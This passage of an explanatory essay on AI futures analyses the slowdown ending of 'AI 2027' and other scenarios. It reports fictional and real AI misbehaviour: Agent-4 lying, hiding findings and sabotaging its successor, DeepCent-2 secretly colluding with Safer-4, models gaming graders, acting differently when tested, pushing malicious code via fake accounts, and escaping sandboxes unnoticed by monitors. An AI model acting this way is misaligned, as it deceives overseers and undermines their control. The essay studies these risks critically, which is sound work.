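Information security, another of the catalysts, looks weak. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours interviewer Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies believe China has probably already penetrated the companies and could take whatever it really wanted. If so, a careful project could suddenly lose its lead. Kokotajlo also described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of a few top models, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. That would make the second scenario less likely, because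 copies of one model are likely to share faults and miss the same deceptions.

Regulation has been harder to win than that scenario requires, at least by Karnofsky's 2025 account of hostility to even moderate proposals. The evidence on whether alignment is easy is mixed. Models have gamed their graders, as in the OpenAI training run described earlier, but that is very different from seeking power.

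The Future of Life Institute has since changed its emphasis. Its next creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), asked for material to teach people about the risks of superintelligence. In 2022, Aguirre helped present the worldbuilding contest and its visions of life with AGI. In 2025, he argued that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence for now and should develop other kinds of AI instead.

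## The slowdown ending of AI 2027: what happens in it

Kokotajlo had warned the contest's entrants against giving themselves an easy world, and in April 2025 he published a scenario of his own. He had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, where he wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They wrote it one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

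The authors did not quite expect events to move as fast as in the story. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the crucial advances, but their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander told readers to think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

### The road to the vote

OpenBrain is a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead. It uses its AIs to build better AIs, so its research keeps speeding up. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its newest model, Agent-2, and pass it to DeepCent, the company around which China has gathered its best researchers. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. DeepCent is two months behind.

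Agent-4 is misaligned. It wants to continue doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to design a successor that serves Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. An older model notices signs of sabotage, somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the government puts its own people on a joint Oversight Committee that supervises the company. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

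In the race ending, OpenBrain adds some safety training and monitoring but continues development at almost full speed. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and wins the trust of the American government. America and China build up armies of drones and robots, then make peace by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The AIs that design it are misaligned, and it secretly serves them. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everybody with biological weapons.

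### From the vote to superintelligence

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been exchanging thoughts. The copies now have to send each other messages in English, which weaker AIs can read. Agent-4 has told many lies by this point, and its copies must keep inventing new ones to cover for the old. The researchers collect these lies and use them to train a lie detector. (AI companies already had lie detectors, but those raised so many false alarms that everyone ignored them.)

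OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. All of them say the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but when pressed on the details, they contradict each other. Agent-4 has in fact mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models, and has hidden this because it wanted to use the knowledge to align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

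The researchers then build Safer-1, the first in a series of models, which reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking. Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster than it would have been without AI, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, so a year's worth of ordinary progress now takes about 18 days instead of five.

OpenBrain spends October training this weaker model while DeepCent catches up. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The United States has 70 per cent, but the part OpenBrain doesn't get is scattered among small sites or needed for critical uses. The leaders of the five companies could fight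 this in court, but they accept token payments in exchange for places in the merged project. The Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

By December the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. China expects to fall far behind. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get a slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Inspectors could check that chips are switched off, or each country could fit its chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. The engineers think this could work. But neither government wants to be seen to give in, and neither is convinced that the devices would stop the other from cheating, so the talks produce nothing.

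The race resumes. DeepCent's researchers suspect that their own AI is misaligned too, but they can't stop without falling further behind, and China's leaders settle for a quick fix that everyone in the room thinks will probably work. By February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up research 200 times and DeepCent's model 150 times. When American leaders ask Safer-3 for advice, it says they could hold back and let China win, race for an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal. The President decides to race.

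Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April. Some of the people responsible for checking it beg for more time, but they are refused because DeepCent is close behind. The slowdown has lasted only a few months, and AI research is now much faster than before the vote.

### The treaty that the machines negotiate

In June the two governments hold a summit, each advised by its own AI. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2, the latest Chinese model, is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans say they can prove this if China lets them examine the model, but the Chinese think this is a trick. China agrees to run some tests on its own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security on those computers, and the talks make no progress.

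In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray the country. They agree that Safer-4 will get the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't much care what happens on Earth, and in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources it will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

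*AI 2027* compares the division of resources to a calculation in game theory, and some invented numbers show how it might go. Suppose DeepCent-2 has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a tenth of everything the two AIs want. By fighting, DeepCent-2 can expect

0.2 × 90 = 18 per cent

of the original resources, and Safer-4 can expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent. Any deal that gives DeepCent-2 between 18 and 28 per cent is therefore better for both, provided they agree about the odds and neither can break the deal later.

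Human diplomats could make this calculation too, but in December they had no way to stop the other side from cheating. To prevent cheating, the AIs jointly design Consensus-1, an AI that will enforce the treaty regardless of any later orders. Both countries are to replace their chips, under international inspection, with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. The inspectors don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to fight and defeat the Consensus-1 machines in its own.

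The public sees only a decoy version, a peace treaty that gives each country nearly everything it wants. Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation truthfully to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the decoy. Both governments sign, and the news delights people in both countries.

It also helps the American Vice President, who is running for president. He was trailing badly in March but is five points ahead by September. The committee has given both parties about the same access to Safer-4 for help with speeches and policies, and he wins easily in November. The following years are very prosperous, and a very small number of people still control the AIs.

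### Whether this counts as doing without exceptional coordination

The December talks attempted exceptional coordination and failed. The merger stops five developers, but the president orders it, and its purpose is to make a sixth faster. OpenBrain therefore gets an aligned superintelligence without any binding agreement to halt or slow AI.

The July treaty comes three months after superintelligence, so the story still counts as muddling through, but it matters a good deal to the ending. Without the treaty, an aligned superintelligence and a misaligned one would be in an arms race that could turn into a war. AI 2027 gets to an aligned AI without exceptional coordination, but keeping the peace afterwards takes something very like it, which the AIs provide.

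The governments also change their minds a little too conveniently. Leaders who would not trust monitoring devices in December agree in July to replace all their chips. The story attributes this to persuasive advice from the AIs, alarm at the pace of change and public support for a deal. Taking that advice is a fatal mistake for the Chinese government, because its AI is lying to it.

People in the race ending are just as pleased with their treaty, which also relies on an AI called Consensus-1. The outcomes differ because one of the two negotiating AIs in the slowdown ending is on the side of at least some humans, though nobody could tell this from the text of the treaty.

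### The authors' disclaimers and their challenge to AI companies

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how the world could "successfully muddle through", given luck, rude awakenings, hard work on alignment and decent people winning power struggles. They wrote it by starting from the committee's vote and asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They did not want anyone to read it as advice. They think the committee was right to slow down, but they reject many of the other choices in the story and call its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic.

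*LessDoom*, a blogger's response posted the day after the scenario came out, expressed doubt that these disclaimers would work. Because one ending leads to abundance and the other to extinction, it argued, most readers will naturally take the first for a policy endorsement. The team has since published the plan it does recommend, *AI 2040*.

The authors also wrote that many people, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. They asked those with this aim to say so clearly by writing a scenario of perhaps ten pages, which could start from the present or branch off from *AI 2027*. In a footnote, they added that most companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, except that these companies expect their AIs to be aligned from the start. The authors had found in private conversations that most people at the leading companies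 did not think they would need to slow down at all.

No AI company appears to have written such a scenario. The closest is *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which Anthropic published in May 2026 and which is about competition between the United States and China. In the better scenario, democracies have a commanding lead in AI. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. That is six to twelve times the lead OpenBrain has when it finds out about Agent-4, so a company could slow down with far less risk of being overtaken. But arguing for a longer lead doesn't answer the question Kokotajlo and colleagues had asked, which is what a company would do with its lead.

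Anthropic's economists published another set of scenarios in September 2026. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), they cover growth and employment over the next four years and range from an effect like the internet's to one with no historical precedent.

More than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta have asked the American government to help build a plan for slowing down AI development, according to Nolan (2026).

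### Doubts about the politics

Max Harms, who complained of miracles in the MIRI review, objected to the politics at almost every step. Harms did not see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, and thought leaders used to managing people would probably call for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of AI. If one country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, people who wanted to go faster would take their models abroad and start again there. Harms thought only a global moratorium was likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get. If Harms is right, the scenario requires exceptional coordination.

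The first of these objections is weaker than it looks. In the story, the White House takes more control of OpenBrain partly because the company is becoming too powerful and voters are angry about jobs. A president could slow the company down for those reasons without understanding misalignment. Understanding it matters more in the following months, when the government has to accept a weaker AI while its lead disappears.

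Harms also thought the calm election was wishful thinking. If AI were going well and the government were this involved, Harms argued, Trump would probably try for a third term, and the dispute over that could break up the cooperation the ending depends on.

Another weak point is OpenBrain's lead over other American companies. Harms expected several of them to stay nearly level. In the comments on the MIRI review, someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors agreed that the race now looked closer than the team had assumed. A follow-up story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind.

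This makes the merger much harder to believe. Executives whose companies have already lost might well accept token payments. But a company one month behind could catch up while OpenBrain spends October retraining, so its leaders would have good reason to go to court. They could also fairly ask why the company that built Agent-4 should get their computers.

The follow-up makes one more change because it now treats it as plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". Harms had made the same point. Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would know that a committee might shut it down, and would arrange its escape in advance. In the original story, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because it can expect people to trust it with more and more, but that is a good reason only while it thinks the committee will vote in its favor.

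### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

The main complaint in *LessDoom* is about China. The blogger argues that American companies should not slow down, because that would make Chinese companies much more likely to win, and that *AI 2027* has no ending in which they do. Anyone serious about a unilateral American slowdown should write that ending.

OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, so the blogger isn't quite fair in saying that the scenario ignores this drawback. OpenBrain recovers because the merger gives it five times DeepCent's computing power. Without the merger, it would have had only twice as much and might never have recovered. An ending in which the slowdown happens without the merger would be worth reading, but the scenario doesn't include one.

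A reader replied to the blogger that when one side in a race slows down, the other can slow down too. The reader also thought that the two countries might be able to cooperate, and that Chinese leaders seem more worried about AI and less interested in racing than Americans assume. The scenario partly supports this. China seeks an arms control agreement in August 2027 without success, and in the race ending China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders reject the offer because they are winning.

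The reader's best point was that who wins matters only if the winner's AI is aligned, since a misaligned AI kills everybody whichever country built it. DeepCent does not align its AI in either ending, so if it had pulled ahead, the Chinese government would have lost control along with everyone else.

The committee doesn't know this when it votes, and its evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Suppose it thinks Agent-4 has a 70 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that racing ahead with a misaligned Agent-4 ends in disaster. Racing then goes well at most 30 per cent of the time, so slowing down is the better choice if OpenBrain has more than a 30 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and getting it to superintelligence before DeepCent does. If the committee thought the chance of misalignment was only 10 per cent, slowing down would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the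 time to be the better choice, and the argument about China would be very hard to answer.

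## The slowdown ending of AI 2027: how the AI gets aligned and whether that would work

The vote to slow down gives OpenBrain time to build an AI it can trust, and the ending is happy only because the company succeeds. It goes back to models whose thinking people can read, finds out how they go wrong, and changes the training until they no longer do.

### Written reasoning and neuralese

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before producing that token. A chain of thought gets around this limit because the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. The model's supervisors can also read the chain, but this helps them only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows the reasoning the model actually used. A model might instead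 reach its answer some other way and then write a plausible justification for it.

Text is a narrow channel, though. If a model chooses from about 100,000 tokens, each one carries

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

of information. Between its layers, the model passes along lists of several thousand numbers. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a token. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain feeds these lists straight back into the model's early layers, so that Agent-3 and Agent-4 can think for a long time without writing anything down. The scenario calls this neuralese. It compares an ordinary model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep making notes, and a model with neuralese to someone who can simply remember.

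Without the notes, people can no longer check the AI's thinking themselves, so researchers have to ask it to translate its thoughts. By September 2027, even Agent-3 can't understand Agent-4's. When the scenario came out in 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, and they guessed the reason was that it makes training less efficient. They added that the story would be more optimistic if the first AIs to automate AI research still thought in English that mostly reflected their actual reasoning.

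### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

To make Safer-1, OpenBrain starts from Agent-2's pretraining and leaves out the neuralese. It avoids rewarding the model for nice-looking thoughts, since that would mostly teach the model to write them. Programs called paraphrasers reword the reasoning so that copies of the model can't pass hidden messages through their choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

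Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as Agent-4's did. But people can see what it is thinking, so it can't plot for long without somebody noticing.

*AI 2027* adds in a footnote that Agent-4 helps to train Safer-1, because AI research has become too fast for people to manage alone and OpenBrain thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. This gives a hostile AI a chance to sabotage its replacement. The danger is somewhat reduced because people can read Safer-1's written thoughts, so a planted goal would have to guide the model's behaviour without appearing in them.

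The researchers then try many ways of training. Each time, they compare the new model's reasoning with the Spec, OpenBrain's written list of goals and rules for its models. If the Spec demands honesty and the model's reasoning includes the thought that a result would look better without the failed experiments, the researchers know that this version of the training failed, and roughly how. They might also limit what the model learns about its own situation during parts of the training, have AIs debate each other, or spend 40 per cent of the training budget on alignment instead of 1 per cent.

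By January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned, has thoughts that people can read, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-2 helps develop Safer-3, a much smarter model with an architecture like Agent-4's. Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's thoughts, though people can't.

Safer-3 designs Safer-4, the superintelligence. The safety case for Safer-4 (a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI is safe to use) seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. OpenBrain plans to repeat the process indefinitely, with earlier models overseeing each new one.

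| Model | Date | Aligned? | Who can follow its thoughts? | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | No | Neither people nor Agent-3 | 50 times, later 70 |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | No | People | 20 times |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | People | About the same as Agent-4 |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Yes | Safer-2 | 200 times |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Yes, but people can't confirm it | Earlier models, if the plan works | Not given |

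### What the readable model costs

OpenBrain pays an alignment tax when it replaces Agent-4 with a slower researcher. In three months, Safer-1 would make

0.25 × 20 = 5 years

of ordinary progress, and Agent-4 would make

0.25 × 70 = 17.5 years.

Using Safer-1 instead of Agent-4 therefore loses up to 12.5 years of ordinary progress. Agent-4 could do in 26 days what takes Safer-1 three months.

This probably overstates the loss. The speed-ups apply only to better algorithms, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of AI progress at the time of writing. The other half comes from more computing power, which OpenBrain keeps and soon adds to. Research can also run out of improvements to find. If only ten years' worth remained, Agent-4 would find them all in 52 days and then stall. The gap after three months would then be five years instead of 12.5. Safer-1 also gets faster with further training,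 and Safer-2 makes up most of the lost speed by January.

The disadvantage of using readable models is temporary, because OpenBrain gives them up as soon as Safer-2 can confirm that an unreadable one is safe. A company that insisted on reading every model's thoughts would remain at a disadvantage.

The strategy depends on four assumptions:

- A model that reasons in readable text does so honestly enough for people to catch it plotting.
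- Researchers can find a training method that works within weeks.
- Each aligned model can make sure that the next one is aligned too.
- A readable model can be capable enough to do the research.

### Whether readable reasoning stays honest

Researchers usually call this monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

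OpenBrain could make its models harder to monitor by breaking its own rule against training their chains of thought to look nice. *AI 2027* warns that such training could make AIs adept at sending each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. OpenBrain has to follow the rule while rushing to train one model after another.

Even without such a mistake, a model may do much of its thinking outside its written reasoning. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could get worse. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

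凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes some of the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model tested managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

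OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. OpenBrain uses a great deal of reinforcement learning and model-written text, so Safer-1 would probably have both problems.

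A model's written reasoning can also contain errors that help justify what it is doing. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

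A supervisor who trusted that reasoning would have concluded that nobody was in danger. OpenBrain's researchers could make the same mistake with Safer-1, especially if its actions also looked harmless. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

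OpenBrain could reply that Safer-1 doesn't have to be perfectly frank, as long as it can't plot at length in secret. A plot lasting weeks takes much more thought than a 40-minute maths problem. Without neuralese, the model would have to keep its notes in English or work out the plan again each time. Järviniemi and colleagues also learned a lot from the bad justifications, which they could hardly have done with a model that thought in neuralese.

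The alternative is to watch only what a model does, and this has become less reliable too. In another of the British tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2, which the institute tested before release and with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about

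0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 per cent

of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Whether a month is long enough to fix the training

OpenBrain develops Safer-2 in about a month. Hundreds of new researchers work on it, and AIs do most of the thinking. At 20 times the normal speed, a month equals 20 months of ordinary research. But the 20-fold figure measures progress in making AI more capable, where researchers can usually tell from a test score whether an idea worked. Whether a model has good values is harder to score, and the researchers judge this largely by reading its thoughts.

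Max Harms's main technical objection in the MIRI review is to how OpenBrain uses what it reads in its models' chains of thought. Harms agrees that leaving out neuralese, adding paraphrasers and not training the chain of thought are good steps. But Harms considers selecting hard for models that seem safe an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training an AI against the tool meant to check it. Although OpenBrain never rewards a model for nice thoughts, it discards every model with bad ones until it finds one that passes.

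Suppose that 5 per cent of the training methods OpenBrain could try would produce an aligned model, and that reading the thoughts exposes 90 per cent of the misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 methods, 50 are good, and 95 of the 950 bad ones slip through. The chance that a method which passes is a good one is

50 ÷ (50 + 95) ≈ 34 per cent.

If reading the thoughts exposed 99 per cent of the misaligned models, only about ten bad methods would go undetected, and the chance would rise to about 84 per cent.

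So selection helps a great deal in both cases, compared with the 5 per cent OpenBrain started from, and this is probably the best reply to Harms. The researchers can also work out why a method failed and design the next one accordingly. But OpenBrain doesn't know how many misaligned models it misses. It could make some models misaligned on purpose and count how many its readers catch, which is the kind of experiment the scenario includes among the possible techniques. However, a model that has become deceptive by itself may be harder to catch than one that researchers made deceptive for a test.

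The problem is worse when models suspect they are being tested. The British institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 reports. During its own audits, Anthropic had investigators examine the internal states of Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the investigators' readings connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

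XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute already disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they noticed the test. OpenBrain would have to answer the same question about Safer-2 within weeks, but it has some advantages. Researchers can see when a model writes that it suspects a test, and Anthropic's audit shows that tools for reading internal states can pick up some of what a model doesn't write. OpenBrain also plans to limit what its models know about their situation during parts of the training, although a cleverer model is more likely to work it out anyway.

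### Passing trust on to models that people can't read

The step from Safer-2 to Safer-3 resembles one that already failed in the story, when Agent-3 was supposed to oversee Agent-4 but could neither read its thoughts nor keep up with it. The gap between the models is no smaller the second time. Agent-3 made research 25 times faster in August, and Agent-4 made it 50 and then 70 times faster, two to three times Agent-3's speedup. Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4's 70, and Safer-3 reaches 200, nearly three times as much.

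But Safer-2 is a better overseer than Agent-3, which tended to tell the researchers what they wanted to hear. Safer-2 is aligned and should report faults honestly. OpenBrain has also learned that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models, and the company can presumably use those discoveries on Safer-3.

These are good reasons to expect a better result, provided that Safer-2 is aligned. If it only seems to be, it can do what Agent-4 planned to do and pass its own goals on to a successor that people can't read. Adding more models to the chain wouldn't correct the mistake, because each would inherit the wrong goals and vouch for the next.

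Harms's complaint about miracles fits this part best. Harms also asks why OpenBrain doesn't emphasize corrigibility more. In the race ending, Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which Harms thinks amounts to making Agent-5 corrigible. OpenBrain instead tries to instil the entire Spec. If Safer-2 wanted above all to let people correct it, they could still repair any other mistakes in its values.

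One answer is that a corrigible AI needs somebody to correct it, and the people in charge of OpenBrain don't trust each other with that power. They do move slightly towards Harms's view by changing the Spec to emphasise that AIs shouldn't help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. This protects the chain against a conspirator on the committee, but not against the committee approving a bad goal by mistake.

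By the time Safer-4 arrives, hundreds of thousands of copies are doing research at 40 times human speed, and the human researchers can't keep up. They know they have only one chance, because if Safer-4 is misaligned they will find out too late. In the race ending, a defender of the AIs tells a sceptic that the safety cases are convincing and that nothing bad has happened. The sceptic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, and the defender concedes that they aren't proofs. The sceptic turns out to be right. In the slowdown ending, people have much the same evidence about Safer-4, which happens to be aligned.

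This also matters for real companies. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, and has so far relied partly on chains of thought to achieve it. A company that moved to an architecture like Safer-3's would lose the readable chain of thought and have to rely on what another AI told it. It could reduce the risk by having its last model with a readable chain of thought check the new safety case, since finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than writing the argument. But Safer-2 might not understand an argument about a superintelligence, and *AI 2027* doesn't say how the researchers would know.

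### Whether a readable model can be capable enough

A critic writing on LessWrong in October 2025 argued that models which reason in text would never become good enough to do Safer-1's job. The critic compared models by their 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The critic assumed that a superhuman programmer must succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a month, or 160 working hours. Models' 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50 per cent horizons, so a superhuman programmer would need a 50 per cent horizon of 800 hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

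The critic then estimated that reinforcement learning could lengthen a model's horizon by 20 times at most, so pretraining alone would have to produce a horizon of 40 hours. Pretraining had given GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of the time, a horizon of about 30 minutes. Extending the trend to 40 hours gave a training run of roughly 6.6 × 10²⁹ calculations, but the critic thought the world had only enough text for about 2 × 10²⁷, or 1/330 of that. The critic concluded that the first superhuman programmers would use neuralese or some new design, and that OpenBrain could not go back to readable text without giving up the abilities it needed.

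The estimate was much less certain than it looked. The critic's own 95 per cent range for the training run went from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10³², and the supply of text would be just enough for a run at the low end.

Models have also improved a lot since then. By late 2026 the leading ones, which still write out reasoning that monitors can read, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even if they could reliably handle only eight-hour tasks, they would need just a 20-fold improvement, or between four and five doublings, to reach 160 hours. *AI 2027* cites measurements by the research group METR in which the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every seven months up to 2024 and every four months after that. At those rates, models would reach 160 hours in 17 to 30 months.

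But Safer-1 has to be better than a superhuman programmer. When Agent-3 reached that level, it made research only four times faster, because writing code is just one part of the work. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, so it also needs good judgement about which experiments to run. Longer time horizons don't prove that a readable model can have this judgement, though the critic's argument doesn't rule it out.

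The critic was probably too pessimistic about ability, but right that ability and readability conflict. The argument about running out of text counted mainly what people had written, and developers can get around that limit by training on text written by models or by using more reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, both methods can give models more control over their chains of thought. A developer copying OpenBrain's strategy might therefore have only a short time in which its models were clever enough to do the research and people could still trust their chains of thought.

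## Scenarios that rely on slower progress, rival AIs or strong defences

People survive the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* because a committee votes to slow down and researchers then fix the AI within months. Other authors describe tolerable outcomes in which nobody makes such a decision. In some, AI improves or spreads slowly enough for society to adjust. In others, good defences discourage a misaligned AI from attacking, or several powerful AIs obstruct one another.

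### The Plateau

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations. In the slowest, "The Plateau", AI companies run out of good text to train on, and model-written text is a poor substitute. They turn to reinforcement learning, using programs called verifiers to grade the AI's attempts at a task. This works for narrow tasks, but every field needs its own verifier, and the AIs often learn to trick it. Meanwhile, a trade war and disappointing returns discourage investors.

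In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, gambles on a final training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In the good ending, "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better than earlier ones. AI shares crash and many start-ups close. But small, cheap models that run on phones keep spreading, and people have time to get used to them. Doctors learn to check an AI's diagnosis before acting on it, and large organisations use AI to defend themselves against hackers. By 2029 most people regard AI as just another tool.

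Nobody solves alignment in A Bright Winter. The Centre for Future Generations explains in its methodology that alignment matters less if AI never automates AI research, because AI systems are then less likely to become very capable or act independently. It counts research as automated once AI agents could make the whole process at least three times faster. The scenario is safe only while AI stays below roughly that level.

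In the bad ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the gamble succeeds. Four months later, another company releases a similar model for anyone to download, with safeguards that are supposed to survive retraining. A research group removes them by December 2027, and criminals use the uncensored copies to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. The two endings share the same history until mid-2027. The outcome then depends first on whether a training run works, which is luck, and then on whether a company releases its model.

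### The British government's slower futures

GO-Science gives two of its scenarios the same score for AI capability, 1 out of 5, but they turn out very differently. (Even at 1, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.)

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power and current designs, and a shortage of good data about specialised work. Public opposition, legal liability and unreliable performance stop organisations from giving AI much freedom. The economy gains little, and the job losses fall mostly on junior staff. Defenders generally find and fix security holes fast enough to keep up with attackers. Still, fake media have damaged trust in elections, and many young people depend on AI companions.

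In "Open Frontier", the models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the private ones, and businesses give them far more access. Attackers usually stay ahead of defenders. Occasionally an AI escapes its operators' control, gathers resources and avoids shutdown. In GO-Science's judgement, then, slow progress isn't enough by itself, because it also matters who has the technology and what they let it do.

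The most prosperous of the tolerable futures is "Augmented Growth", in which AI keeps improving quickly. By 2030 it can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. But it replaces people slowly, because electricity and computing power are scarce, law and custom keep humans involved in most tasks, and firms mainly use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. After some dangerous incidents, developers have made their systems much safer, and allied countries have agreed on safety standards. These fall short of exceptional coordination because they do not halt or slow development and only partly bind rivals.

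GO-Science says the economy in this scenario could grow by as much as a third during the 2030s. That is

1.33^(1/10) ≈ 1.029,

or just under 3 per cent a year. This is a modest return on machines that can do most remote jobs, and it shows how much the scenario relies on obstacles to using them. GO-Science warns that the obstacles may not last. It does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is.

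### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that history should lead us to expect such obstacles. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. In their view, AI has large effects only after all three.

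Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns also slow the adoption of new technology. Epic, an American health software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use as an early warning. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

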